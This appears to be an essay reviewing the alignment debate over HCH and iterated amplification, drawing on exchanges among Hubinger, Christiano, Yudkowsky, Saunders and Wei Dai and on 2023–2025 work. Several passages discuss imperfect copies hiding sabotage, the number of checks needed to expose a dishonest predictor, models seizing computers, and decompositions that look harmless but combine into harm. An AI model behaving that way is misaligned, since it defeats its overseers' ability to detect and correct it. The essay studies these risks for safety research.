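Hubinger wrote that HCH is "just a bunch of humans after all". A commenter replied that society is also a bunch of humans, and it frequently does things no intelligent person would decide to do. The commenter thought that if the argument fails for ordinary groups, there is a significant risk that HCH would be dangerous in unpredictable ways.

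Copies of one person avoid some of society's problems. In a separate discussion of why large organisations fail, one participant pointed out that everyone in a real institution has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. That makes institutions poor evidence about HCH, where nobody has a career to advance. But bad outcomes don't require selfishness, since the assistants who tripled YouTube's view count were all trying to help.

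Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man's replies are in perfect Chinese, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the whole system does understand it, but points out that the man can't use it to order the food he likes. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, good people who operate the parts of a computation can't make it good if none of them understands what it is doing.

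Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument didn't assume they do. He thought a system becomes misaligned only when something in it is searching hard for results that nobody wanted. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still set up a harmful search between them, which would bring back the original problem.

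Hubinger makes a similar argument in his May 2020 overview. He thinks we should be able to ensure that people do all the searching and planning in the tree, because it contains only people and we can control what they do. He contrasts this with "memetic selection", in which ideas spread because they are good at spreading. He accepts that people in the tree might carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, but expects that researchers can address this.

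However, this kind of selection is hard to avoid. In Christiano's example of a search through a million proposals, the most persuasive proposal may win even if every copy behaves sensibly.

### Telling people not to search

Hubinger's answer is to give the people instructions, in particular not to run arbitrary programs, which could turn out to be dangerous AI systems that no copy understands.

William Saunders thought this left out the difficult part. He had already argued, when comparing copying with training for approval, that H could still search for the answer with the highest approval. He thought that writing instructions to prevent this in a highly capable system could take significant further alignment research. Hubinger responded by classifying both schemes Saunders had compared as training for approval. That settles what to call the schemes, but if H searches for approval, a perfect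 copy of H does too, so the argument for HCH still depends on the instructions.

Saunders also pointed out that engineers can restrict the alternatives to HCH. In a debate, they could allow only sentences from a fixed library, or single quotations from a human-written text. The judge could reject anything he didn't understand, and a model trained to imitate him could reject anything unlike its training examples. Much of the safety Hubinger finds in HCH may come from restrictions like these, which other methods could also use.

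Even so, Saunders agreed with Hubinger that copying was more likely to be safe for problems that people can divide without searching, and he wanted to use it as much as possible. He was less sure how many such problems there are. For example, he didn't know how a tree could discover better ways to divide questions than people already use, unless it searched for methods that people would approve of.

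### An HCH that only does arithmetic

Wei Dai raised the same problem for overseers who see only small messages. He was unsure how they could do anything complicated without running arbitrary programs. Hubinger agreed, but said this was an objection to HCH's capability, not its alignment. He thought there were many good reasons to doubt that HCH would be capable enough, and was skeptical only of the arguments that it would be misaligned.

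Dai answered that if ability doesn't matter, anyone can make HCH safe by telling H to answer simple sums and refuse everything else. Every copy follows the instruction, so the tree never harms anyone. The claim that HCH is aligned therefore means little until someone specifies how capable HCH has to be.

Hubinger called this a good point and restated his claim. He thinks that if we give real people careful instructions, the resulting HCH is more likely to be too weak than misaligned. He preferred to talk about HCH for a particular H, because nobody knows what strange things people might have to do to reach a given level of ability.

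The restated claim is more modest. It is a guess about which of two failures is more likely, and it would be true of the H who only does sums. A weak HCH would also be a serious failure by Hubinger's own standards. He writes in the overview that doing nothing is quite safe but still unacceptable, because an alignment proposal should also help reduce the danger from AI in general. His argument needs a set of instructions that makes HCH both safe and useful, and nobody in the discussion proposed one.

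He did give reasons to think copying could be useful. Training a model to imitate written answers is ordinary language modeling, so it benefits from general progress in that field. Language may be enough for the first important jobs, such as helping to design the next AI system, even if it would never teach a robot fine movements. He answered the complaint that copying treats trivial and important answers alike by saying that engineers can choose the most useful questions or give some answers more weight, and that perfect imitation would still have the lowest loss. These points concern only how easy the training is. Hubinger accepts that the tree itself would fail if hard problems need flashes of insight that a group of people can't reproduce by splitting questions.

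### Copies of Bob

A separate dispute concerns the copies. In a 2021 exchange under another of Hubinger's posts, a commenter named Edouard described Bob, a clever man who wants the best for humanity. If we could simulate Bob's brain fast enough, he would have a million years to think for every year we waited. Since we can't, Edouard understood Hubinger's plan as training a model to behave like Bob and speeding up the model. He expected Yudkowsky to object that nobody can find a trustworthy enough Bob.

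Yudkowsky objected instead that somebody will build dangerous AI in an easier way long before anyone can copy Bob well enough for the copies to do the work of an army of Bobs. He said the copies available before then will be imperfect, and that using them for vast amounts of work will "kill you". He added that extremely complicated arrangements would eventually break even a faithful simulation of Bob, but he expected HCH schemes to fail long before that.

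He had explained in 2018 that he expects good copies to come so late because he thinks imitating someone is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go exactly like Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, is harder than beating him. People are much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. So a model that perfectly imitates a person has to be more capable than that person, and the engineers need to trust this model before they can begin.

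Yudkowsky nevertheless found exact imitation exciting, because it avoids what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose we ask for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. We can easily test whether it solves the cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. A system trained only on the test might write a program that also sends signals, whereas an exact copy of an honest programmer would leave them out, just as the programmer would.

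Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on what kind of error it makes. A copy that is exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent would probably still be safe. There is no such assurance for a copy that people merely can't tell apart from Christiano, because it could hide anything they can't detect. If engineers only know that the copy's output is numerically close to the original's, Yudkowsky expects any assurance of safety to disappear quickly, since a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes.

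He also estimated how much work it would take to expose a dishonest copy. In a scheme he attributed to Christiano, engineers train many predictors of human behavior and check them against real people wherever the predictors disagree. Suppose a dishonest predictor assigns one millionth of its probability to sabotage. The probability it gives each real message is then one part in a million lower than an honest predictor's. After a million checks, its odds relative to the honest predictor are multiplied by (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 0.37. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million checks. With a million predictors, some will gain an advantage by chance, so he doubled the figure to 14 million. Each check uses a day of a person's thinking, so the total is about 56,000 working years.

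Christiano guessed that a few checks per bad predictor might be enough, though he called the mathematics tricky. By then he had become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons, and said he had only ever offered it as one possible approach.

### What the copies are supposed to be trying to do

Hubinger replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 that the objection was fair against anyone who just trains a model to imitate Bob and then amplifies it. He wouldn't consider such a model safe to amplify, and perhaps not even safe to train, because it might have a different goal that happens to make it behave like Bob. But he still thought that amplifying the actual Bob would very probably be safe and superhuman, so a model that was really trying to imitate this amplified Bob might be acceptable.

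Even that isn't enough, because a model whose goal is to imitate Bob as well as possible has a reason to seize more computers. Hubinger suggested a model whose goal concerns only its outputs, not the state of the world. What counts as its output would also have to stay the same for the model, whatever else it learned. He thought such models could be simple enough for training to find, but he was sketching a research program and listed further problems with it.

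In this version of the argument, HCH is a target for the model, and most of the danger lies in getting a model that aims at it. Another commenter argued that an AI system that imitates people is at least as safe as those people if it copies them correctly and has the copies do the kind of research the people would really do. The commenter expected HCH to be less safe and less capable than ordinary researchers because it changes how they work, so perfectly copying a trustworthy person isn't enough to make the tree trustworthy.

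In 2018, Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think it was plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He wanted a stronger overseer, with access to the model's reasoning, to detect harmful side effects. He also wanted methods for finding situations where a model would behave badly, or for proving that it wouldn't. Imperfect copies could then "mess up all over the place" without becoming dangerous, as long as none of them was searching for something harmful. He said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either method was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

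Hubinger's defense of HCH relies on what a perfect copy would be like, while Christiano's has to work for copies that are far from perfect. Knowing that the limit is a tree of people therefore supports Christiano's argument less. Yudkowsky's objections to inexact copies challenge Hubinger's argument more directly, although Hubinger agrees that inner alignment has to be solved separately first.

### HCH as an ideal since 2023

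By 2023, HCH had a smaller role in Christiano's descriptions of the field's plans. OpenAI had just announced a program to align very capable AI with the help of automated researchers, and Wei Dai asked how it related to iterated amplification. Christiano replied that the safety argument of Jan Leike, one of the program's leaders, depended on whether a team of weaker agents could catch a stronger one, not on whether HCH was good. He thought that neither debate nor iterated amplification was likely to keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, but that dividing up tasks remained a core part of all the leading laboratories' approach.

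Dai then asked Christiano for positive arguments that HCH is a good target despite the flaws in human reasoning. He pointed out that human reasoning seems very unreliable, that almost everyone is overconfident, and that experts hold what he considers mistaken views even on subjects relevant to alignment. The best candidate for such an argument is Christiano's earlier hope that a careful H corrects errors faster than he introduces them, which Christiano called an intuition.

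Researchers still use ideals that resemble HCH. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes "amplified oversight", which aims for feedback as good as a person could give if he were much better placed to judge. In its example, an AI system points to the lines that contain a possible flaw in a contract of several thousand pages, and a person can quickly say whether they defeat the contract's purpose. As in considered judgment, the standard is what a person would conclude with enough help. But the help comes from AI systems that explain their own reasons, and the person judges one output at a time, so the argument that the limit contains only people doesn't apply.

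*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) says that iterated amplification builds alignment directly into a strong system, but that people find it hard to divide complex tasks. It proposes training a stronger AI to divide them, so that an AI of about human ability can judge the parts. This addresses Wentworth's complaint that good divisions are hard to find. But it also gives up what Hubinger valued most, because a person no longer decides which questions to ask. A misaligned AI could choose parts that each look harmless but are harmful together.

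Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, returned to outer alignment in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (27 November 2025), where he described it as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than the overseer. He didn't mention HCH. He wrote that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reading their output, so the hard version of the problem hadn't arrived. He also called for oversight methods that improve without correct answers to learn from, which is close to what iterated amplification was supposed to provide.

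The same essay gives some support for copying. In early 2024 Hubinger had estimated a 5 to 10% chance that training a model only to predict text would lead to catastrophic misalignment. He lowered this to 1 to 5% because such models had remained predictors through much scaling instead of developing their own goals. He was most worried about models that learn by trial and error to pursue long-term results in the world. This fits his earlier preference for imitation over rewards, but it doesn't show that predictors would remain safe in a tree, or that they could predict a person well enough to build the tree.

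In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported little progress in 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, even though his team's oversight research had focused on them for much of the year. He didn't really know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning. If he is right, the result is better evidence about those tasks than about the value of extra thought, but fuzzy questions are also where people most wanted an enlightened judgment.

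In a forum discussion that refers to models released in 2025, participants considered whether HCH itself was at fault. The original poster observed that AI companies were improving models mainly by rewarding answers that a program can check. The poster suggested that language models might not reason well enough for amplification to take them very far, or that people might not either, in which case HCH "was never going to work". One commenter thought that language models had a fixable deficiency, but that HCH had a separate limit because thinking can't replace missing evidence. Running an experiment often takes far less work than working out the result, and for a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors eventually ruin any prediction.

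The same commenter noted that much of the recent progress came from letting a model take a long time to solve a problem and then training the model to solve it faster, which is close to amplification followed by distillation. Someone replied that the model first needs a sense of which lines of thought are promising, and that it can learn this from the many mathematics and programming problems whose answers are easy to check. In HCH, H would need to have that sense already.
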